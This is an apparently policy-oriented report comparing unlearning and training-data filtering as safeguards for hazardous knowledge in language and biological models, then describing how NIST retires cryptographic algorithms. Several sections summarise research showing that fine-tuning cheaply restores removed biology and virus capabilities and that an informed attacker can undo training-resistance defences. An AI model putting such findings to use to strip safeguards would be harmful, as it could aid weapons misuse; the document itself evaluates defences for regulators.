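| Forgotten material | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity questions (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
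| Biology questions (Xiao and colleagues) | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Dates of events (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Celebrity facts, Llama 3.2 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Celebrity facts, Qwen 2.5 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Gradient ascent does badly everywhere. The other two methods are hard to rank because their results vary so much. NPO looks fairly durable on celebrity facts in Llama 3.2 but useless on biology, where RMU does best. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, found that NPO and related methods generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better than RMU does. This fits the celebrity results for Llama 3.2 but contradicts the biology results. If a regulator approved methods by their rank on a single test, that ranking might not hold for another subject or model.

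A modest rise in the celebrity scores may reflect guessing as well as recovery, because the scores start from zero, whereas guessing would get about a third of the questions right.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tests ten earlier defences, including RMU, NPO and several methods designed to resist retraining. The unlearned models initially scored roughly 20% to 34% on WMDP's biology questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised all of their scores above 60%, and the paper concludes that none of the earlier methods could withstand it.

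The experiment shows that the defences did not keep the models from becoming good at the exam again, but it doesn't show how much of that ability was in the weights beforehand. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, also raised its score, from 48% to over 60%, so some of the improvement must have come from new learning or practice with the questions, and *R* would be above 1 for every method. For an open-weight model, the defences' failure may be the more important finding, since an attacker doesn't care whether a capability is recovered or new. A regulator who wants to know whether unlearning achieved anything still needs the comparison with a never-taught model.

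Newer methods can still do very well on ordinary tests but badly when researchers retrain the model on the forgotten material. *BLADE* (August 2026) presents a method that had the highest combined score among eight methods when another AI model judged the answers about TOFU's fictional authors. It also reports that both this method and its closest rival "suffer under this attack" when retrained.

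Ren and colleagues found no theory guaranteeing that gradient ascent or its variants remove the data's influence, and no direct experimental evidence that they do. They think the underlying difficulty is that a model spreads each piece of knowledge over a huge number of parameters, mixed with everything else it has learned. Reversing the training signal doesn't necessarily undo all the changes that training made to those parameters.

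### Methods that claim to remove more

Because the old weights may still hold the knowledge, Lee and colleagues propose replacing them through distillation, which trains a new model to copy an existing model's outputs. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. In this version, a developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the result into a model with random weights. The new model is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs, so hidden knowledge that doesn't show up in those outputs should not transfer.

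Distillation after unlearning worked well on the small Korean and arithmetic tasks. Some distilled models relearned the forgotten skill about as slowly as a model that had never been taught it, as expected if the skill had been removed. But results depended on the unlearning method used before distillation. RMU was relatively poor at unlearning arithmetic, since it damaged addition and subtraction while leaving some multiplication and division, and distilling from the RMU model helped less.

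Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model, so the researchers also developed a compromise. They damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise.

The original weights are intact at *α* = 0 and entirely gone at *α* = 1, while *β* sets the size of the noise. More damage made the forgotten skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the compute, a modest saving. The bigger advantage over filtering may be that the developer only has to label about 0.01% of the training data, instead of sorting all of it into harmful and harmless.

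On a more realistic task, the advantage mostly disappeared. The researchers applied the method to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and tried seven ways of making it relearn the WMDP material. It resisted relearning better than it had after unlearning alone, but lost an average of 4.88% on MMLU, a standard exam covering many academic subjects. Several rival methods were equally good at balancing resistance to retraining with preserving other abilities. Lee and colleagues suggest they didn't repair the model for long enough, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. They expect a developer with more computing power to do better, which is plausible, but nobody has shown this on a large model.

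Xiao and colleagues' method is cheaper because it keeps the existing weights. They start from an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's internal signals vary a lot along a few directions, which reflect patterns common to many texts, and only slightly along thousands of others, which they call minor components. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the signals along the few main directions. Retraining on related text quickly restores those, because the text shares the same patterns. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the fraction of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

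1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*),

where *σ*² is how much the signals vary along that direction, *T* is the amount of retraining and *c* is a constant. Suppose an attacker trains long enough to reverse 90% of the change along a main direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would reverse only about 2%. So the method removes the main directions from the calculation before unlearning begins, which concentrates the changes in the minor components.

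By itself this barely helps, lowering *R* on the cybersecurity questions from 0.90 to 0.87 when added to RMU. The good results come from combining it with two techniques from earlier work. One disrupts the outputs of particular layers. The other, CIR, filters each weight update to remove patterns that the forgotten material shares with other text. The table gives *R* for those two techniques together, and then with a third added, either the minor-components method or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes don't undo the unlearning.

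| Combination tested by Xiao and colleagues | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer disruption and CIR | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| The same, with minor components | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| The same, with SAM | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

All of these are far better than gradient ascent or NPO, and the models lost at most about a point on MMLU. It is less clear that the minor-components method caused the improvement. Much of the improvement came before the researchers added it, and SAM beat it on cybersecurity. The samples are also small. The biology set has 144 questions, and the researchers held back a fifth of them, about 29, for the final test. A difference of three percentage points is therefore about one question, although partial credit in the scoring smooths this a little.

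The combination held up on models from two other families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers also designed an attack specifically against it, which targets the model's internal signals and assumes that the attacker has a copy of the original model. A real attacker with that copy would simply use it, so this test is more demanding than most downloaders could mount. Gradient ascent failed this test completely. After the attack, the model treated with the minor-components combination scored about 28% on both hazardous subjects, little better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether clever prompts could extract the knowledge.

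Yang and colleagues propose another method, which adds a penalty during unlearning when neurons begin to suppress the forgotten answer more strongly, so the model has to weaken the neurons that support the answer. In the celebrity tests, it allowed less recovery than any of the six existing methods, on both models and under every kind of retraining. But after they retrained on the larger share of forgotten facts, one model still got 29% of the remaining ones right.

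No one outside the teams that invented the distillation and minor-components methods appears to have published a retest of them. Outside retests seem important because later tests found weaknesses in earlier defences. In 2024 a group led by Domenic Rosati introduced RepNoise, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning can't easily restore them. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by the group, and after a more thorough search than they needed for other methods, they got its accuracy as high as that of the original model after fine-tuning. RepNoise was also among the defences that failed in Rosati's own 2026 comparison. SAM, which another team had proposed to make unlearning more durable, gave inconsistent benefits when Xiao and colleagues tried it with several methods.

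The 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues also introduces a different kind of defence, SpecDef, which leaves any knowledge in the weights and aims to make further training fail. It rescales parts of the network so that the model's answers barely change but ordinary training becomes unstable. When the researchers tried to retrain a protected model, it broke down before it could relearn anything, and this also worked on a model with 20 billion parameters. However, they proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of defences that rely on slowing training down, including SpecDef. A protected model could therefore pass a relearning test that uses standard training software, even though an expert could still recover its knowledge.

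## Does filtering the training data fail in the same way?

Filtering usually fails in a different way from unlearning. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge that remains in the model, whereas a well-filtered model never learns it in training. Filtering can still fail if the filter misses hazardous documents, if the model learns much of the subject from documents the filter allowed, or if somebody teaches it the subject after release. A relearning test is meant to detect hidden knowledge, so a filtered model can pass it and still be poorly protected.

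### How developers build a filter

The simplest filter searches every training document for listed words, such as the names of pathogens, and drops the documents that contain too many of them. This is fast, but it treats a newspaper report on an outbreak much like a laboratory manual. A classifier, a small AI model trained on labelled examples, can do better. It scores how hazardous each document looks, and the developer drops everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text.

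At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six designs, which ranged from matching names to asking a large language model to judge each document against written rules. They scored most of them by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. The large model did best, with 0.96 out of a possible 1, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94.

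These scores came from documents that an AI model wrote for the test, and they were a poor guide to what happens in training. When the researchers trained new models on filtered data, a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the large model's judgement left the model slightly better at hazardous questions than no filter. The small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would get 25%, so this filter removed (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25), or about 33%, of the model's accuracy above guessing. The unfiltered model was already weak, so this is limited evidence about models good enough to be dangerous.

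### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

If a filter keeps a subject out of the training data completely, the model never learns it, so retraining has to teach the facts from scratch instead of recovering them. A completely filtered model therefore meets the definition of removal, because it never had the knowledge.

However, the definition doesn't specify how much teaching a filtered model needs, and it may not need much. The model is like a beginner in the Portuguese class who already speaks Spanish. It has learned English, chemistry and most of biology, and has only one narrow subject to catch up on.

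### Deep Ignorance

The main evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), using all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others. They meant the filtering to remove facts that are fairly harmless themselves but stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

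The word list came from about 24,000 biology documents. In the full design, any training document with at least two listed terms went to a classifier and was dropped if the classifier flagged it. More than 90% of documents passed the word list and needed no further check, so filtering took little compute. A stronger version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list flagged, about 8% in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, and dropped about 5% of documents in that phase.

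The researchers also had to revise the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which have four options each. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, and they showed no loss on general tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading.

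O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They estimated that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards applied after training. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal signals for hazardous text, much as RMU does. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon weakened circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

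However, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the same experiment as a measure of how much retraining restores the lost performance, and put the cost of that retraining at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. Getting the data may be harder. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder still to assemble. If so, the protection comes mostly from the scarcity of the data and would largely disappear once somebody published a good dataset.

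The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers to test what happens when the missing information is in the prompt. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when retraining and pasted text were used together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds.

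### Finer filters and larger models

A harmless document may contain one hazardous paragraph, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of the rest of biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

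Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend for models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the excluded subjects and stayed small on the others. This is encouraging because leading models are far larger than any of these.

But the slowdown only describes learning from filtered data, and an attacker will retrain the model on medical text. When Rathi and Radford did this with their largest models, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to catch up with the unfiltered one as a model treated with RMU did. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, but found a far bigger advantage over safeguards applied later. The experiments differ in subject,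 model size and how they measure recovery, so it is still unclear how much more durable document filtering is than unlearning.

The choice of filter also affects other safeguards. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

### What gets past a filter

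Models can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. To see how much a filter's mistakes matter, they deliberately mislabelled some tokens. When the filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A lower threshold for removing tokens can compensate for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

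A filter that works today may not be strict enough for a later model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A filter could then fail without anyone attacking it, because the developer reused it for a stronger model.

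Removing everything the filter flags may not be enough either. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained image generators on collections in which a safety filter had found no unsafe pictures, and the generators still produced unsafe pictures. The result held with other filters and with real images from the web, so one filter's misses don't explain it. The generators may have combined what they had learned from harmless pictures. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is less durable for toxic language than for scientific fields because precise facts come from only a small share of documents. Producing unsafe images seems more like producing toxic language than like knowing a scientific field, so the image result is weaker evidence against filtering out a scientific field.

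### Biological models

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers often use filtering as the main safeguard. Evo 2, for example, is an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of the training data so that the model would not help anyone design a dangerous human virus. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's performance on human viruses. Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher, praised the precaution in The New York Times (2026) and said that developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere."

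Outside researchers have since retrained the model on some of the data that had been filtered out. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that this restored some ability, but not much. The retrained model predicted unfamiliar viral sequences better than the original did. It also did better than a control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria, but that difference was not statistically significant. On a test of recognising one worrying kind of mutation, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool.

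Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery depended on how closely the new data resembled the data that had been filtered out. With close relatives of the missing viruses, recovery took less than an hour on one chip. With more distant relatives, it was slow and incomplete, or didn't happen.

Before any retraining, the same team fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal signals. The formula predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Evo 2's ordinary output was almost useless for this task. Nobody had trained Evo 2 to hide anything, although the result looks like suppression. It had probably learned patterns from the permitted DNA that also apply to viruses. A language model that had never trained on DNA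 did clearly worse under the same procedure, so the examples used to fit the formula can't explain the whole result.

The predictions were still poor, with a correlation of about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls this accuracy far too low for reliable misuse. Maiwald and colleagues also note that ESM 2 is relatively bad at viral proteins, so matching it is a modest achievement.

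Neither team had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models, of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

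Retraining on the missing data then made even the largest model match its unfiltered counterpart, for less than $80 of computing power. The cost rose with model size and might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but it would have to rise far above $80 first. The estimate excludes the work of finding the data, which is reasonable here because most of the sequences are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering such models slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also warns that AI systems can now help people remove the safeguards, so attackers' lack of technical skill may not protect these models for long.

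### Retiring a filter without retiring filtering

Regulators therefore need a different failure test for filtering. Evaluators should compare the filtered model with a twin trained on unfiltered data and measure how much ability the filtered model actually lacks, including when they paste relevant text into the prompt or examine the model's internal signals. They should also estimate how much data, expertise and computing power it would take to bring the filtered model up to its twin's level.

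Slow relearning by itself is not good evidence that a filter worked. In their paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which was trained on all the hazardous text, and made it relearn more slowly than the filtered model without changing its outputs.

Training a second large model would be expensive, so developers might have to train pairs of small models and extrapolate. The method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* could make the comparison cheaper. It trains one network with a removable module for each sensitive subject, and removing a module gives roughly the model that filtering out that subject would have produced.

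What a regulator should retire depends on the failure. If a filter misses material, the fault lies in that version's word list, classifier, threshold or definition of the subject. Anthropic's two-step filter failed while a simpler one succeeded on the same task, so a regulator whose rule named the two-step filter should have dropped it but still required filtering. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' comparisons, the filter with the broadest definition of the subject removed 42 times as many sequences as the one with the narrowest, but weakened the model's grasp of viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A regulator might reasonably prefer the narrow filter for that model and the broad one for larger models, where the extra filtering had more effect.

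A better filter will not help if anyone can cheaply retrain the model on public data to restore what the filter removed. Evidence that they can would justify no longer accepting filtering as sufficient protection for an open-weight model of viral proteins, but it would not justify dropping filtering for a closed model that strangers can't retrain, or for a subject on which good data is scarce.

To retire one version of filtering, a regulator has to know which version a developer used, and developers rarely publish that. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.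 A rule that requires only "filtering" would treat all these filters as the same technique.

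## How does NIST retire a cryptographic algorithm?

NIST usually retires a cryptographic algorithm in stages, on dates it publishes years ahead. Federal agencies must stop using the algorithm to protect new data, but they can often still use it to read old data. Each decision covers a specific algorithm, key length and purpose, so NIST can drop one weak method without casting doubt on encryption in general. The decisions have force mainly because agencies must use cryptographic products that have passed government validation. A product that relies on a retired algorithm can lose its place on the list of products agencies may buy for new systems.

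### Security strength

NIST rates algorithms by security strength, an estimate of the work needed to break them. A strength of *n* bits means about 2^*n* operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. An attacker performing a billion billion operations a second would need about two weeks to break an algorithm with 80 bits of strength, about 165 million years at 112 bits, and about 11 trillion years at 128 bits.

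NIST publishes the status of each algorithm in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (SP 800-131A), which it first issued in 2011 and revised in 2015 and 2019. The 2019 revision (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) gives the federal minimum for encrypting or signing data as 112 bits, up from 80 before 2014. In October 2024, NIST released a draft of a third revision, which deals with a move to 128 bits.

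A key's strength depends on the best known attack as well as on the key's length. AES with a 128-bit key has 128 bits of strength, because nobody knows an attack much better than trying every key. RSA, an older algorithm often used for digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. Mathematicians have found much faster ways to factor a number than trying every divisor, so RSA needs a 2,048-bit number to reach 112 bits of strength and a 3,072-bit number to reach 128. For signatures based on elliptic curves, the strength is half the length of one of the curve's parameters, so a 256-bit parameter gives 128 bits.

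A signature also depends on a second algorithm. The software first uses a hash function to reduce the document to a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint. An attacker can go after either step, so

strength of signature ≤ min(strength of signing algorithm, strength of hash function).

A 3,072-bit RSA key used with a 112-bit hash function therefore gives a signature of no more than 112 bits.

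These estimates apply only to attackers with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would threaten RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms, though NIST expects AES to remain secure for the foreseeable future.

An agency has to consider how long its data must stay secret as well as how strong the algorithm is today. Barker and Roginsky give the example of data that needs protection for 15 years from 2019. In 2019, 112 bits of security met the federal minimum, but NIST planned to require more from 2031. The data would still have been sensitive in 2034, so the agency should have chosen a stronger algorithm from the start.

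For several years NIST planned to raise the minimum security strength to 128 bits for all algorithms on 1 January 2031. The draft third revision of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) keeps that date for hash functions and for ciphers such as AES. But it would let agencies keep using 112-bit versions of RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030 at their own risk. Agencies will have to replace these with quantum-resistant algorithms anyway, and a strict 128-bit rule would make many of them migrate twice. Barker and Roginsky see no imminent danger to 112-bit algorithms, but would require the move to 128 bits if a practical attack appeared.

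That part of the draft is out of date. In October 2026 NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at every approved key size after 2030.

### The four statuses

SP 800-131A gives each algorithm one of four statuses. NIST approves an acceptable algorithm for use as long as agencies follow the relevant guidance. Agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm, but it carries some risk, and the data owner must decide whether to accept it. Agencies may not use a disallowed algorithm for the stated purpose. Legacy use means that agencies may use the algorithm only on data already protected with it, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

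The 2019 version described an acceptable algorithm as "safe to use", with no known security risk. The 2024 draft drops that assurance and calls the algorithm approved. This seems wise, because NIST knows which algorithms it has approved but can't rule out unpublished attacks on them.

Agencies can make different decisions about the same deprecated algorithm. One might keep using it in a system that holds nothing sensitive, while another decides that the risk to its medical records is too high. The second agency must then treat the algorithm as disallowed for those records, even though NIST has not disallowed it.

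When NIST disallows an algorithm for new data, the algorithm automatically moves to legacy use, which means agencies may still use it to process data it already protects. Without this rule, agencies would lose access to their own archives. When the minimum security strength rose from 80 to 112 bits, for instance, they already held a large amount of data with 80-bit protection and still needed to read it.

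Reading such data carries different risks for encryption and for signatures. An attacker who copied an encrypted file years ago can break the old encryption whether or not the agency opens its own copy, so forbidding the agency to decrypt the file would not protect its contents. Barker and Roginsky instead recommend warning users that the contents may no longer be secret, and revoking or replacing any passwords or keys inside.

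Trusting an old signature is risky because an attacker who can break the algorithm can forge a signature today and backdate it, and the software may be unable to tell when it was really made. In most cases, software should therefore show a warning before relying on the signature. Barker and Roginsky allow an exception where other evidence, such as well-protected local log files, shows that nobody altered the signature before its algorithm lost approval.

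### One algorithm can have several statuses

NIST assigns a status to an algorithm for a particular purpose and, where it matters, a particular strength. The 2024 draft proposes or confirms these:

| Algorithm | Protecting new data | Handling data already protected |
|---|---|---|
| AES | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| AES in ECB mode, for secret data | Disallowed | Legacy use |
| Triple DES | Disallowed | Legacy use |
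| DSA signatures | Disallowed | Legacy use |
| RSA signatures below 112 bits | Disallowed | Legacy use |
| RSA signatures from 112 to just under 128 bits | Acceptable through 2030, then deprecated | Acceptable |
| RSA signatures of 128 bits or more | Acceptable, until the schedule for quantum-resistant algorithms changes this | Acceptable |

The entries for AES show how narrow a retirement can be. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, and a mode of operation is a procedure for applying it to longer messages. ECB mode encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical output and an eavesdropper can see patterns in the message. The draft would keep AES itself but retire ECB for encrypting secret data, while leaving ECB acceptable for a few uses that don't involve keeping data secret.

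An algorithm's status can also depend on what an agency is encrypting. FF1, which encrypts a number as another number of the same format, is acceptable when there are at least a million possible values and disallowed when there are fewer. An agency could use it on nine-digit identity numbers but not on five-digit codes, which have only 100,000 possible values.

NIST can retire an algorithm for some uses and keep it for others, as it did with the hash function SHA-1. In its 2015 policy, NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 to generate signatures, but let them keep using it to verify old ones and to build message authentication codes, which show that nobody has altered a message in transit. Signatures depend on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two documents with the same hash. An attacker who finds a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash can take a signature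 on the first and attach it to the second. This attack doesn't directly apply to message authentication codes, because they mix a secret key into the calculation. If NIST had banned SHA-1 for every use, agencies would have had to replace many systems that the attack didn't threaten.

### The Crypto Publication Review Board

NIST also has to check whether the documents that specify its algorithms are still sound, which is the job of its Crypto Publication Review Board. According to NIST's *Background and Approach*, the Board aims to review each publication at least every five years, or sooner if a problem arises.

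The Board first invites public comments on the existing text, while NIST staff do their own review. It then proposes a decision, publishes a summary of the staff's analysis, and invites comments on the proposal. After considering these comments, NIST announces the final decision. Outsiders can therefore point out weaknesses before NIST takes a position and object to the proposal before it becomes final.

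NIST's *Publication Decision Options* lists five possible outcomes. The counts below come from the 23 publications listed in NIST's *Completed Reviews* as of May 2026.

| Outcome | What NIST does | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaffirm | Confirms that the text is current and leaves it unchanged | 1 | SP 800-56B, on setting up shared keys with RSA (January 2026) |
| Update | Corrects errors or clarifies the text, with no technical changes | 3 | FIPS 197, which specifies AES (May 2023) |
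| Revise | Makes significant changes, after more public comment | 12 | FIPS 180-4, on hash functions (March 2023) |
| Convert | Withdraws the publication but moves some of its content elsewhere | 1 | FIPS 198-1, on message authentication codes (November 2022) |
| Withdraw | Withdraws the publication, normally on a date it has announced in advance | 6 | SP 800-102, on proving when somebody made a signature (July 2025) |

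None of the six withdrawn publications specified a cipher or a hash function. Three were guides from 1998 to 2001 on how agencies should use digital signatures and related technology. So the Board mostly withdraws or rewrites old documents, and NIST is more likely to retire an algorithm by revising a publication, or by changing the algorithm's status in SP 800-131A, than by withdrawing a whole publication. Withdrawn documents stay online with a cover page showing their status, because people who maintain old systems still need to consult them.

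The review of FIPS 180-4 shows how long the process takes. This standard specifies SHA-1 and its successors, the SHA-2 family. NIST published it in August 2015, so a review was due in 2020 under the five-year target. The Board invited comments on 9 June 2022 and accepted them until 9 September. On 15 December it proposed revising the standard, and the same day NIST announced a timetable for retiring SHA-1. The second comment period closed on 31 January 2023 with no comments, and NIST announced its final decision to revise on 7 March.

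After nine months, NIST had decided only that the standard needed a revision. It still had to write the new text, announce the draft in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and take another round of comments.

Most reviews take longer than that. The median was about 13 months, and the fastest took about four. The slowest took 31 months and covered GCM, a mode of operation for AES that also detects tampering. Public comment rarely changes the outcome. NIST's final decision differed from the Board's proposal in only one of the 23 reviews, when NIST chose to revise a document on encrypting storage devices that the Board had wanted only to update. The proposals for nine publications received no comments. The second round of comment may still be worthwhile, since it takes little effort and gives vendors several weeks' warning, but much of the scrutiny has to come from NIST's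 own staff.

The Board has also missed its five-year target. Of the 23 publications, only one was less than five years old when its review began. The delay is partly due to a backlog, since the earliest of these reviews began in May 2021, when many of the documents were already old. The AES standard, for example, was more than 19 years old. But newer cases are late too. NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* lists a guide to key management in specific applications that dates from January 2015, and the Board did not begin reviewing it until July 2025.

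NIST may skip the formal review and withdraw a publication immediately in an emergency, for instance if somebody discovers a technical error that could harm users.

### How NIST enforces a retirement

SP 800-131A is a non-binding guideline. Its statuses take effect largely through FIPS 140, a binding Federal Information Processing Standard that sets security requirements for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that carries out encryption, and can be a complete product or a component of a larger one.

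NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes how a vendor gets a module approved. An accredited independent laboratory tests the module, and officials from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. If the module passes, they issue a certificate and put the module on the active list, normally for five years. Federal agencies that need to protect data with cryptography must use a validated module. If they use anything else, the government treats the data as unencrypted, however good the encryption is.

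This rule gives NIST control over what vendors can sell to the government. When it retires an algorithm, it can stop accepting new modules that use it and move existing ones to a historical list. NIST's *Validated Modules* says that agencies should not put historical modules in new systems, but may buy them for systems that already use them. An agency that keeps one running must assess the risk itself. NIST can also revoke a module's certificate, after which agencies may no longer use the module.

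NIST's rule on the historical list was once stricter. In a notice about a policy that took effect in February 2017, NIST told agencies not to buy modules from the list. The present rule is more practical, since an agency with a thousand identical devices may need to replace a broken one without replacing the others.

The five-year limit works like a sunset clause. A certificate leaves the active list after five years even if nobody has found a problem, so the vendor has to get a new validation under the current rules. NIST also retires whole versions of FIPS 140 this way. Certificates under FIPS 140-2 moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

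A single retirement can affect a large part of the market. When NIST retired an older group of random number generators, which produce the unpredictable values that keys depend on, the consultancy Corsec counted 1,332 certifications that left the active list in the first phase alone. For comparison, the active list now has somewhat more than 1,000 modules.

However, NIST doesn't always move existing modules to its historical list. Its published table of retirements gives the last date for submitting a module that uses the algorithm and the date on which existing modules become historical, but four of the ten entries have no date for existing modules. In two others, including the one for Triple DES encryption, only modules validated under the newer FIPS 140-3 had to move. A module can therefore stay on the active list after NIST has disallowed one of its algorithms, and the agency using the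 module has to make sure that nobody protects new data with that algorithm. NIST crosses out retired functions in its public records of tested algorithms so that buyers can see which parts of a product are no longer approved.

### Two deadlines in 2017

NIST's *Archived Notices* describe two retirements scheduled for the end of 2017 that had very different outcomes. One concerned older methods of key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. A replacement standard already existed, so NIST kept to the schedule. It moved modules that used the old methods to the historical list and accepted only compliant submissions from then on. Vendors whose modules needed no technical change had until the end of June 2018 to correct their paperwork and certificates.

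The other deadline concerned key establishment, the methods by which two computers agree on a secret key. From 2018, NIST was going to allow only the methods in its own standards. But two months before the deadline, it announced that it would not enforce this rule yet, because common internet protocols used methods that its standards did not include. Some of those methods were better than NIST's because they made certain programming mistakes less dangerous, and NIST was rewriting its standard to include them. Enforcing the rule on time would have penalised vendors for following good practice.

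The protocols also used PKCS #1 v1.5, an old way of encrypting keys with RSA that attackers can exploit unless programmers take special precautions. NIST had left it out of its standard to encourage people to switch to something better. But websites and encrypted email still relied on it, so NIST asked the public whether it should keep the method as deprecated. It kept accepting new modules that used the method until the end of 2023, six years after the original deadline.

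Putting a date in a document was easy in both cases. They differed mainly in whether the approved alternatives matched what people were using.

### Limits of the system

Like FIPS, NIST's statuses bind only federal agencies, and don't cover their national security systems. Companies that sell to the government have to take the statuses into account, and they often ship the same product to everyone, so the rules affect other customers too. Even so, transitions are slow, and *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports NIST's estimate that past cryptographic ones took 10 to 20 years.

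NIST is also slow to revise the rules. Comments on Barker and Roginsky's draft of the third revision closed on 4 December 2024. In mid-2026 the security firm Encryption Consulting still listed the 2019 version as the latest final one, and NIST doesn't appear to have finished the revision since. The proposal to retire ECB mode for secret data has therefore been pending for about two years.

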